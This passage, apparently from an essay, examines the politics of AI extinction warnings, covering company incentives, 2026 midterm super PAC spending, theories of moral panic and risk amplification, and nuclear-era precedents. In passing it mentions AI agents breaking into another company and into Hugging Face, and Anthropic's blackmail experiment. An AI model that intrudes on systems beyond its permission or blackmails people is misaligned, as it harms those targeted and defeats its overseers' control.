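Amodei's defenders can answer that even a sincere company needs rules that bind its rivals. Axios called the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each of two companies values a shared slowdown at 3, a shared race at 1, racing alone at 4 and slowing alone at 0. Each does better by racing, whether its rival slows down (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). Both therefore race and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get from a shared slowdown.

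David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, attacked the AI companies by telling them that they could avoid building superintelligence by simply agreeing not to. Part of the answer is that such an agreement might be illegal. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors, might prevent a coordinated pause. But companies that care only about profit could also want a legal way to stop competing. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by any other name". Companies could request a binding slowdown out of concern about safety or to protect their profits, so the request alone doesn't show which motive they have.

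Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier AI development, promised to admit evaluators too, and saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but he later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Neither man committed to limiting the speed of development, the part of the plan that would cost them most.

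Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI safety advocates don't raise the alarm to help AI companies. But he saw a real risk that many of them were "too cozy with AI companies" and reluctant to propose remedies that would hurt the companies much. If he is right, the companies' influence shows in what advocates ask for. An advocate who has friends at Anthropic, or hopes to work there, may describe the danger honestly and still prefer evaluators to a ban.

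### What a motive can prove

A speaker who profits from a claim may be lying, exaggerating or telling the truth. Probability theory offers a way to work out how much such a speaker's word is worth. After hearing a warning, a reader should revise the odds that the danger is real as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(warning if the danger is real) / P(warning if it is not).

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance (odds of 1 to 9) that the next generation of AI will be dangerous. A researcher with nothing to gain would give a warning 80 percent of the time if the danger were real and 20 percent of the time if it were not. The warning is four times as likely if the danger is real, so the odds rise to 4 to 9, or about 31 percent. A company that profits from alarm might give the warning 80 percent of the time in either case. Its warning is then no evidence either way, so the reader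 should stay at 10 percent and not go lower because of the company's motive.

The same scepticism applies to people who deny the danger. Huang sells the chips that companies use to train AI, and Gomez competes with the companies he accuses of forming a cartel. Campaigners have interests too, since an organisation that raises money to prevent a catastrophe would struggle if its donors stopped expecting one.

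Statements that hurt the speaker deserve more weight. For example, OpenAI had little to gain by admitting that its agents had broken into another company. Evidence that doesn't depend on the speaker is even better. The victim of that attack could give its own account, but outsiders can't check Amodei's forecast of what a swarm might do in a year.

### The campaign against the "doomers"

Opponents of AI regulation are running a moral campaign of their own. Sacks's phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" echoes President Eisenhower's warning about the "military-industrial complex" and implies that fear of AI is a business. In Joel Best's terms, the campaign's grounds are that a well-funded minority is frightening the public and slowing American progress. Its warrant is that progress is good and that America should lead it. Its conclusion is that there should be a light federal law, preferably one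 that overrides stricter state laws. These campaigners therefore also want a rule, even if its main purpose is to prevent other rules.

Their claim about money is partly true, because donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on AI safety over a decade. But the industry's side raised money much faster. Its main political organization is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the network said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. The biggest donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The network has one arm for Democrats, another for Republicans, and a non-profit that can run advertisements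 without naming its donors. Sacks later launched his own super PAC.

Public First, on the other side, wants stricter rules and gets part of its money from Anthropic. In Yandle's terms, Anthropic was a possible bootlegger openly helping to pay for the Baptists' campaign. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
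|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter regulation | Light federal regulation |
| Spending | More than $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won in November 2026 | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided |

Leading the Future had a win rate of 85 percent, compared with 59 percent for Public First, but it supported many candidates in safe seats, which can raise a win rate considerably. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that Leading the Future took as its model, claimed to have backed the winner in about 92 percent of its races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

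The two AI networks fought their most expensive battle in a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, the architect of the state's AI law. Public First spent $15 million to support him, and he lost. But Leading the Future lost support over its victory. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million. In October the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

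By then the networks had nearly stopped supporting candidates directly. According to an Intercept analysis relayed by HR NEWS, they had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, and only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. In the final weeks, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million trying to save Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost, in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024 (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

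The midterm results don't clearly show how much AI influenced voters. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thought that anger about data centres had helped the Democrats win control of Congress. But the Democrats had a good year almost everywhere. Several Republicans whom Public First supported also lost (UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*), which suggests that a candidate's party often mattered more than their position on AI. Dislike of data centres is also a poor measure of how many voters fear extinction.

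The winners also did not always agree with the donors who had paid for their advertisements. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails".

The network may not need loyal allies, however. A federal law has to pass the House and the Senate and avoid a presidential veto, so its opponents can block it at any of these stages. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, reminded the other side after the election that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate.

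## How researchers study campaigns about catastrophic risk

Sociologists, lawyers and political scientists have developed several methods for studying public alarm, mostly about subjects other than AI, such as youth gangs, toxic waste and war. These methods can help explain how a warning about AI spreads and how it affects politics. People also use them to argue that the danger is imaginary, but none of the methods can show that on its own.

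### Moral panic analysis

The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the term "moral panic" famous in 1972 with a study of the Mods and Rockers, two British youth groups whose seaside scuffles became a national scare. Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, compares Cohen's account, which follows a panic from the first news reports to new laws, with a checklist that Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda published in 1994. They listed five criteria:

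- **Concern.** People worry more than before about the behaviour of some group, as polls, news coverage or lobbying can show.
- **Hostility.** They treat the group as an enemy of respectable society. Cohen called such groups "folk devils".
- **Consensus.** Society, or at least some part of it, broadly agrees that the threat is real and serious.
- **Disproportion.** The concern is greater than the actual harm justifies.
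- **Volatility.** The panic erupts suddenly and soon subsides.

Researchers can look for four of these in polls, newspapers and public records. To establish disproportion, they also need to know how large the harm is. Sometimes this is known, as when reporters checked the campaigners' figures for missing children. But even crime figures can be disputed. Stuart Hall and his colleagues argued that street robberies had not increased when British newspapers began reporting on "mugging" in the early 1970s, a claim that Critcher calls controversial.

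Nobody can count past extinctions caused by AI. One rough measure of the danger is

expected deaths = probability of extinction × number of people alive.

If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, a 1 percent probability of it means 80 million expected deaths, while a probability of one in ten million means 800. The present campaign would look small compared with 80 million deaths and perhaps excessive compared with 800. Anyone who calls it a moral panic therefore assumes that the probability is low, and has to defend that assumption with evidence about AI rather than about campaigners.

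Scholars disagree about whether researchers can judge how much concern a risk deserves. Slačálek argues in *Morální panika a její kritici* that science cannot determine how much concern is proper. Cohen thought social scientists should assess whether people exaggerate a problem, and stressed that an exaggerated problem may still be real. David Garland observes that calling a reaction a moral panic has become a standard way to deflate it, so a researcher who uses the term has taken a side, perhaps without meaning to.

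### Orben's cycle and a Dutch test

Many people doubt warnings about AI because earlier generations worried about technologies that now seem harmless. In 1941 the American pediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, describes a cycle that repeats with each new technology:

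1. The public becomes worried, often because people believe that technology changes society and that they can't control it.
2. Politicians respond to the worry but leave it to scientists to find the answers.
3. The scientists start almost from nothing, because they have no theory that connects the new technology with older ones.
4. Before they can give useful advice, another technology arrives and the public starts to worry about that instead.

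Parts of Orben's cycle resemble the history of AI safety. For example, the British government responded to the alarm of 2023 by setting up an institute to test models. But Orben is mainly concerned with children and how they spend their free time, so her cycle fits the fear that chatbots harm teenagers much better than the fear of extinction. Mistaken fears about radio and comics also don't prove that the next fear is mistaken, since a technology can be dangerous in a way that radio never was.

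Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, looked for a panic about ChatGPT in the Netherlands while it might still have been starting. They collected 2,056 news articles from January to October 2023 and surveyed a panel of Dutch adults several times over the same months. A computer model classified every sentence that mentioned ChatGPT, and each article received the score

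sentiment = (positive sentences − negative sentences) / all sentences mentioning ChatGPT.

Coverage rose and then fell, its overall tone stayed about the same, and the share of negative sentences declined. If a panic had been building, coverage should have increased and become more negative, and readers should have become gloomier.

| Survey answers | Jan–Feb 2023 | Mar–Apr | Jul–Aug | Sep–Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
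| Had heard of ChatGPT | 56% | 73% | 84% | 88% |
| Expected effect on society (1 = none, 7 = large) | 4.83 | 5.17 | 5.09 | 5.11 |
| Direction of the effect (1 = worse, 7 = better) | 3.58 | 3.32 | 3.54 | 3.59 |

On the last scale, whose midpoint is 4, the average respondent expected ChatGPT to make society slightly worse but did not become more pessimistic over the year. People who saw more coverage were more likely to learn that ChatGPT existed. The tone of that coverage had no detectable effect on their opinions, which fits poorly with the theory that newspapers create panics.

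Dubèl and colleagues offer three explanations. ChatGPT may differ from earlier technologies because it mostly threatens the jobs of highly skilled people, while panics usually concern vulnerable people. Journalists and governments may have learned to respond more calmly. Or the panic may not have happened yet, since few children used chatbots in 2023.

The study is a useful check on the assumption that every new technology causes a panic, but it covers attitudes to ChatGPT rather than to extinction risk. The Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement in the middle of the study period, yet the study would have included an article about the statement only if it mentioned ChatGPT, and the model would then have scored only the article's attitude to ChatGPT.

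### Do the five criteria fit the AI campaign?

Goode and Ben-Yehuda's criteria for a moral panic require concern to rise. Polls show plenty of concern about losing control of AI, but in those taken before 2026 it had held steady.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, found that socioeconomic and environmental risks were the most common in news coverage, whereas *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* claims that existential risk gets most of the attention. They collected 31,252 English-language articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used an AI model to help sort the harms in them by type. They could retrieve only 17.5 percent of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls, and their categories were too broad to isolate extinction. Still, their result makes it unlikely that extinction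 dominated the news in those years.

It is also unclear what people mean when they say they are worried about AI. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that "AI" does not refer to a single kind of thing. They describe protesters' posters that show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures on how much water chatbots use. A researcher who counts all of these as concern about AI is combining several different worries.

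Examples of hostility towards AI are easy to find. Luccioni and LaCroix report that vandals attacked Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, that activists threw balloons filled with acid at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam, and that students booed graduation speakers who mentioned AI. Someone also threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. But the graffiti at Mila called for burning data centres, and people oppose data centres for many reasons besides fear of extinction.

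The target is also unusual, because folk devils are typically people with little power, such as immigrants or teenagers, whereas AI executives can hire lobbyists and call the president. Luccioni and LaCroix call the alarm an inverted panic because the industry's own leaders spread it and its target is an imaginary, superhuman version of their products. This describes some company statements well, but not the campaigns to ban superintelligence. Goode and Ben-Yehuda thought elites usually played a marginal role in engineering panics. They put more weight on popular feeling combined with organised groups in the middle ranks of society, which better describes ControlAI or the Future of Life Institute.

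For a few days in September 2026, politicians on the left and right seemed to reach some consensus about AI risk. Fortune (2026) reported that within about 48 hours of Jacob Coxon's viral warning, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence. Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill.

Disagreement about AI risk is much better organised than in a typical moral panic. President Trump opposes a slowdown, and super PACs such as Leading the Future campaign against strict regulation. *Why They Disagree* (2025) catalogues speakers' arguments about AI risk. Six speakers blamed complacency and denial for delaying safety work, two thought that people had learned to fear AI from fiction and culture, and one compared predictions of doom to a new religion.

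Whether this rules out a consensus depends on how much agreement a consensus requires. Goode and Ben-Yehuda require only "a certain minimal measure" of agreement, possibly within one segment of society. Agreement within the AI safety community alone might meet that standard, but almost any campaign would meet it too. This looseness may be one reason that, as Hier (2002) complained, many researchers apply the concept uncritically.

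Campaigners have sometimes exaggerated, as Food & Water Watch did with Evan Hubinger's estimate, and Goode and Ben-Yehuda treat inflated statistics as evidence of **disproportion**. But people can also exaggerate a serious danger. If the median AI researcher is right that the chance of extinction or a similar disaster is 5 percent, then having about 1,100 people working on the risk suggests that society worries too little.

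In *The Last Moral Panic*, Greco and Brown define a moral panic more strictly, as one that rests on an irrational belief that exaggerates the threat. Being wrong about AI would not be enough to meet this definition, because a person can reach a false conclusion by reasonable steps.

The most useful sceptics argue about the danger directly. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) treats the case for extinction as a chain in which AI rapidly improves itself, becomes superintelligent and turns out to have lethal goals, and then examines each link. Critics who call a campaign disproportionate need this kind of argument, but its conclusion has to be strong. If each of the three steps had an even chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would still have a probability of 12.5 percent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). El Louadi also wrote in November 2025, before AI agents broke into Hugging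 Face.

**Volatility** fits individual episodes but not the whole campaign. Searches for "AI extinction" jumped and then fell in 2023, and Walsh (2020) argues in *Social media and moral panics* that social media make societies more prone to such outbursts. But people have campaigned about superintelligence for more than two decades, and they now have offices, donors and draft bills. Goode and Ben-Yehuda allow an issue to return after a panic ends, but steady growth between the peaks fits their model less well.

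Concern about AI may belong to a different category from moral panics. According to Critcher, the sociologist Sheldon Ungar argued in 2001 that anxieties about the environment and biology were replacing moral panics. These newer anxieties were global, often started at the grassroots and had no definitive solution, whereas moral panics were local and seemed solvable.

### How a warning grows on its way to the public

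In 1988 Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed a theory in *The Social Amplification of Risk* to explain why a hazard that experts consider minor can cause a huge public reaction, and why people sometimes ignore a serious one. They compared a risk to a signal that passes through a series of stations, such as scientists, journalists, campaign groups and government agencies. Each station can strengthen the signal, weaken it or change its content. The public's response then affects people and industries far from the original event.

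The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant is a standard example. It released little radiation and caused no known deaths, but it led to stricter rules and higher costs for the whole American nuclear industry. By contrast, radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, causes many lung cancers but attracts little public attention.

Researchers using this approach trace a warning from one source to the next and record what changes. They could follow the blackmail experiment from Anthropic's report to the headlines that didn't mention the fictional company. They could also follow Coxon's resignation, starting with his first post about it and ending with the bills on whistleblowers. Such a study can show who changed a message and what consequences followed.

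However, the word "amplification" implies that the signal had a correct original strength. Nobody knows that strength for AI, so researchers again cannot tell whether a reaction is disproportionate. The theory is also hard to refute, because a researcher can call a strong public reaction amplification and a weak one attenuation.

### Availability cascades and Love Canal

The economist Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein proposed a more specific mechanism in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). When a danger is in the news, people can easily think of examples, so it seems more likely. They then talk about it more, which makes it seem more likely still.

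Kuran and Sunstein distinguished two processes that spread claims about risk. In an informational cascade, people believe a claim because others appear to believe it. In a reputational cascade, people repeat a claim, whatever they privately think, to avoid looking callous or foolish.

A simple example shows how an informational cascade can mislead. Suppose that a danger is equally likely to be real or not, and that each person has a private clue that is right 60 percent of the time. The first two people have clues that point to danger, and they say so. The third person's clue points to safety. Each clue changes the odds by a factor of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the third person's odds of danger are

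1.5 × 1.5 / 1.5 = 1.5.

Danger still looks more likely than not, so the third person joins the other two. Everyone after that faces the same calculation and joins too. A thousand people may end up agreeing, but their agreement contains no more information than the first two clues did.

Kuran and Sunstein's best-known case is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. The Hooker Chemical company buried about 21,000 tons of waste there before selling the land to the school board in 1953. In the late 1970s residents complained of chemicals in their basements, miscarriages and illness. Lois Gibbs, a mother with no political experience, organised them. President Carter declared emergencies in 1978 and 1980, hundreds of families moved away, and Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up toxic waste sites.

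In Kuran and Sunstein's account of Love Canal, campaigners and reporters kept public attention on the danger until doubting it became politically impossible, although scientists had not shown that the waste had made residents ill. The evidence was indeed poor at the time. A widely reported 1980 study of chromosome damage covered only 36 residents and lacked a proper comparison group.

Others think the residents were largely right. Later state studies found no general excess of cancer among them, but did find signs of harm to pregnancies, including more premature births. The population was small, so researchers could easily have missed a rare disease, and the evacuation ended the exposure they would have needed to study. A cascade may well have taken place, but the families could still have been right to leave, even if Congress then spent too much on less dangerous sites.

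The same caution applies to AI. Open letters are designed to show researchers that others share their fears, which is how a cascade starts, but also how people who have been hiding a well-founded worry find out about one another. To tell the two apart, someone studying a letter would have to find out how many signatories reached their view independently. Surveys help with reputational pressure because respondents can keep their answers from colleagues. They help less with informational cascades because people who have read the same book will give similar answers even in private.

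### Securitisation

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde (1998), in *Security*, asked how an issue leaves ordinary politics and comes to be treated as an emergency. They called this process securitisation. A speaker, often a political leader, declares that something valuable faces a threat to its survival and that normal rules are too slow. This declaration is a securitising move, which succeeds if the relevant audience accepts it and so tolerates measures it would otherwise reject, such as secrecy, censorship or rule by decree.

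Researchers who use the theory of moral entrepreneurship study speeches, laws and the reactions to them. They deliberately leave open whether a threat is real. This lets them compare invented threats with real ones, but it also means they can't say which threats are real.

AI campaigners have made many securitising moves, such as when ControlAI defined superintelligence as a national security threat. These moves have had limited success so far. Andy Burnham's government shares some of the alarm, but it would not back ControlAI's bill, and it debated AI through ordinary parliamentary procedures.

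Supporters of faster development claim instead that the threat is China building the most powerful AI first. According to Luccioni and LaCroix, industry leaders use this claim to ask for subsidised energy and looser environmental rules. Two groups can therefore describe AI as an emergency and demand opposite measures. Campaigners who persuade a government that superintelligence is a matter of national survival may prompt it to build one in secret. Wæver himself generally preferred to return issues to normal politics, where opponents can question them.

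Critics of the theory have asked who the audience is and how to tell whether it has accepted a claim. In the American case, the audience might be Congress, the president, voters or the companies, and they don't agree. The theory's focus on dramatic declarations can also lead researchers to miss quieter changes. When export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models in the summer of 2026, officials used existing powers and did not need to persuade the public.

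### Comparative history and the campaigns nobody remembers

Researchers can also compare the AI campaign with earlier ones. Some members of the AI safety community have funded such work to learn what had helped before. In 2015 Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, wrote case studies for MIRI on Leo Szilárd, the physicist who tried to keep research on nuclear chain reactions secret, and on the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA. In 2017 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy published *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, which examined how donors and early advocates had built fields such as bioethics.

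A detailed case study can show that something is possible, for instance that scientists have restricted their own research before anyone was hurt. It can also suggest mistakes to avoid. Muehlhauser's cases included cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology, whose advocates attracted popular interest before they had made much technical progress and met hostility from established scientists. But a few cases can't establish how often a tactic works. The studies' sponsors also wanted lessons for a campaign they already supported, which might influence the choice of cases and the conclusions.

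All comparisons of past campaigns suffer from case-selection bias, because people tend to study the campaigns they remember. If campaigners issued 100 warnings of catastrophe, 20 of them right and 80 wrong, historians might remember 16 of the correct warnings, because a treaty or a disaster followed, but only 8 of the mistaken ones. A researcher who studied the remembered warnings would find that 16 of 24, or 67 percent, were right, although the true share was 20 percent.

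Sceptics can also err by collecting only warnings that proved false. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* describes AI as the latest in a series of panics, "all of which have proven to be wrong", and cites predictions of famine and overpopulation. Early warnings about smoking were correct, so a list that included them would not support that conclusion.

Moral panic research has the same weakness. Critcher reports that the sociologist Alan Hunt accused its practitioners of choosing biased cases. They have usually studied panics that happened, and often ones they considered foolish. Critcher mentions internet pornography and rape as issues that seemed to have many of the necessary ingredients but did not set off a panic. Researchers need such cases to tell which ingredients matter. Even if every successful campaign used frightening stories, the stories might not explain the success, because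 failed campaigns might have used them too.

A better study would choose its cases before looking at how they ended. For example, researchers could collect every warning of mass death that appeared in certain newspapers and scientific journals between 1950 and 2000, and follow each one. They would find some warnings that few people now discuss, such as the fear around 2000 that tiny self-copying machines might consume the living world. They would still miss warnings that no editor printed, and they would have to decide whether ten articles about the same danger count as one warning or ten.

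## Scientists who warned about their own fields: nuclear weapons and recombinant DNA

Physicists and biologists have warned more than once that research in their own field could kill huge numbers of people. AI campaigners often cite these warnings because the scientists understood the technology and in some cases had helped create it. Nuclear weapons proved as destructive as the physicists had feared, though scientists still disagree about how much a nuclear war would cool the planet. No known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining genetic material from different organisms.

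### Szilárd's attempt to keep fission secret

In 1933 Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, realised that a chain reaction might release the energy in atomic nuclei. If a neutron made a nucleus emit two neutrons, those could strike two further nuclei, and so on. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. According to the historian Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, he also proposed in 1935 that physicists in Britain, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. His British colleagues thought the reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he was then considering. They also suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent.

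In January 1939 Szilárd, by then in New York, learned that researchers had split the uranium nucleus. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep such work secret, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!" As Szilárd remembered it, both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilárd thought it meant assuming one would happen and taking precautions.

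They could at least test whether the danger was real. On average, each fission causes

k = n × p

further fissions, where n is the number of neutrons it releases and p is the share of them that split another nucleus. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. By mid-March the Columbia physicists estimated that n was about 2, so at least half the neutrons would have to split another nucleus. A chain reaction looked barely possible. (The true value of n is about 2.5, which lowers the necessary share to 40 percent.)

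They sent their results to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilárd and Edward Teller then argued for secrecy. Fermi disagreed but went along with the majority and asked the journal to hold the papers back.

Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris had just published a similar finding. Szilárd had written to Joliot in February, but mainly to explain a cable he might send later. On 31 March the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled the French with a definite plan. Physicists would submit their papers as usual, to establish who discovered what first, but journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed to help. Niels Bohr doubted that secrecy would work but went along with it.

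Letters and cables between Joliot and Szilard show that the French found the proposal very reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported related work. Later in April, Joliot wrote that he accepted an agreement in principle, but that it would work only if it covered every laboratory able to study the question. Weart adds that the French believed in open science, expected nuclear power long before any bomb, and feared losing credit and funding to rivals who published first. They might have taken the plan more seriously if it had come from Fermi or Bohr instead of two little-known refugees.

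Joliot's group kept publishing. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of Katja Grace's case study, this led several governments to start nuclear weapons programmes. But physicists outside Germany withheld most of their important results from 1940. Grace concluded that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may have mattered little because Germany was far behind for other reasons.

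Secrecy about graphite may have hindered Germany's reactor work less than is popularly believed. In 1940 Fermi's group found that graphite could slow neutrons well enough for a reactor, but did not publish the result. The German physicist Walther Bothe decided that graphite was unsuitable, so Germany depended on scarce heavy water. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024) argues that Bothe was right about German graphite, and that the Americans had an advantage because they could make theirs from very pure petroleum coke. Even so, had Fermi published, the Germans might have realized that purer graphite was worth looking for.

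In August 1939 Szilárd also persuaded Albert Einstein to warn President Franklin Roosevelt in a letter that Germany might build a bomb. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* gives the usual view that this letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. Grace found that the committee Roosevelt set up in response does not appear to have caused American work on the bomb to speed up later. British calculations that a bomb would need only a modest amount of the rare isotope uranium-235 probably had more effect.

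Grace wrote her study to find lessons for AI, and AI Impacts lists Szilárd's patent as a relatively good example of early action against a new risk. The French reply is the closest parallel, since AI companies also say they can't slow down unless their rivals do. But the physicists could settle a central question by counting neutrons, and AI researchers have no comparable measurement. Szilárd was also trying to keep a weapon from one enemy. He was willing to help his own side build it first, which is the opposite of what campaigners for a ban on superintelligence want.

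### From the Franck Report to the test ban

In June 1945, with Germany defeated, a committee of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago advised the United States not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. James Franck led the committee and Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of its report. The committee predicted that other countries would soon master the same physics and that an arms race would follow, and proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place. Szilárd collected 70 signatures for a petition asking President Harry Truman to give Japan the terms of surrender before using the bomb, but it never reached him. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August, and the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in 1949.

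After the war the scientists organised in public. They set up a federation to lobby Congress and founded a magazine, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Rabinowitch edited. The film *One World or None* (1946) presented audiences with a choice between international control and destruction. In 1955 Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell issued a manifesto that led to the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists met from 1957. Szilárd founded the Council for a Livable World in 1962, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Living Legacy of Council Founder Leo Szilard* (2015) credits the council with continuing his work against nuclear weapons.

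The scientists failed to get what they wanted most, which was international control of nuclear weapons. In 1946 an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer among its advisers, proposed an international authority that would control the dangerous parts of nuclear work, not just inspect them. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations, under which no country could veto the punishment of violators and the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and rejected the plan. Historians disagree about whether Baruch's terms ruined the plan's chances. Many doubt that Stalin, who already had a crash programme to build a bomb, would have accepted any plan that let foreigners run Soviet plants.

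Later agreements were more modest, and historians divide the credit for them.

| Outcome | What scientists contributed | Which state interests helped |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian control of American atomic energy, 1946 | They lobbied Congress against a bill that would have given the military more power. | Truman and many legislators also came to prefer civilian control. |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | They documented radioactive fallout. The chemist Linus Pauling collected about 11,000 scientists' signatures against testing. | The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both superpowers, which could still test underground. |
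| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | They had long warned that the bomb would spread, and they helped develop methods of inspection. | Countries with nuclear weapons wanted to stop others from getting them. |

Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), gives scientists a large role, tracing how Soviet and American researchers who knew each other carried arguments for arms control to their governments. Marc Trachtenberg, in *A Constructed Peace* (1999), treats the test ban as part of a political settlement that kept West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons. Both may be right, because a government can adopt scientists' ideas for its own reasons. But the timing suggests that state interests decided when agreement was possible. The scientists failed in 1946, despite enormous prestige and a detailed plan, and succeeded in 1963, when both superpowers saw an advantage in a treaty.

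The world's stock of nuclear weapons fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. It is now growing for the first time since the end of the Cold War, according to Glaser's *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies* (2025). The Princeton physicist Zia Mian thinks this turn away from restraint exposes contradictions in using arms control to end the threat of nuclear war.

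In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that superintelligence might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Advanced AI chips, like enriched uranium, are expensive and come from few suppliers, which supports the comparison. But anyone who steals a finished AI model can copy it, which is impossible with uranium. The agency opened in 1957, when three countries already had the bomb, so it is a precedent for limiting a dangerous technology, not for preventing it.

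### The Doomsday Clock

In 1947 the *Bulletin* put a clock on its cover, with midnight standing for catastrophe. The artist Martyl Langsdorf set it at seven minutes to midnight, largely because it looked good there. The magazine's Science and Security Board now resets it every year. At the end of the Cold War it stood at 17 minutes to midnight, and the board has since begun to count in seconds (Associated Press, *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight over threats from nuclear weapons*, 2026). In January 2026 the board moved it from 89 to 85 seconds before midnight, the closest it has ever been.

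The board does not calculate a probability, so the change from seventeen minutes to 85 seconds, a twelfth as long, doesn't mean it thinks catastrophe has become twelve times as likely. According to the University of Chicago's *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026), the hands move based on whether people have taken steps against the threats. The Clock therefore didn't move during the Cuban missile crisis, which was over within two weeks. The Clock's setting is even harder to check than a p(doom), which at least refers to a particular event.

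The board also combines several dangers in one number. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), it blamed nuclear rivalry, climate change, biological threats, AI and the rise of nationalistic autocracy. An AI campaigner could cite the Clock as expert support, but the board's worries about AI were mostly military use, disinformation and the design of new pathogens. Its main statement did not mention a superintelligence escaping human control.

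### Nuclear winter

In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that a nuclear war would start huge fires, whose smoke could block sunlight. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan then calculated how cold it might get. They called the result "nuclear winter" in a paper that *Science* published on 23 December 1983.

The public had heard about it almost two months earlier, when Sagan, the best-known astronomer in America, described it in the Sunday magazine *Parade* on 30 October. He and his colleagues presented it at a conference in Washington the next day. Dozens of scientists had already reviewed the paper in an unusual private process, but most researchers could not yet read it. In the same issue of *Science*, the biologist Paul Ehrlich and colleagues, including Sagan, wrote that they could not exclude human extinction.

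Turco and his colleagues used a one-dimensional model, which represents the atmosphere as a single column of air. In their main scenario, with explosions totalling 5,000 megatons, land temperatures fell below −20 °C. The model had no winds or seasons, and no oceans, which lose heat slowly and would warm the nearby land. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published results from a three-dimensional model that included more of these effects. They found that northern land would cool by an average of roughly 10 to 15 °C in summer, bringing temperatures closer to those of autumn than winter. They concluded that the worst global outcomes were now very improbable, but they still expected serious damage to agriculture and many deaths from hunger.

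| Estimate | Scenario | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
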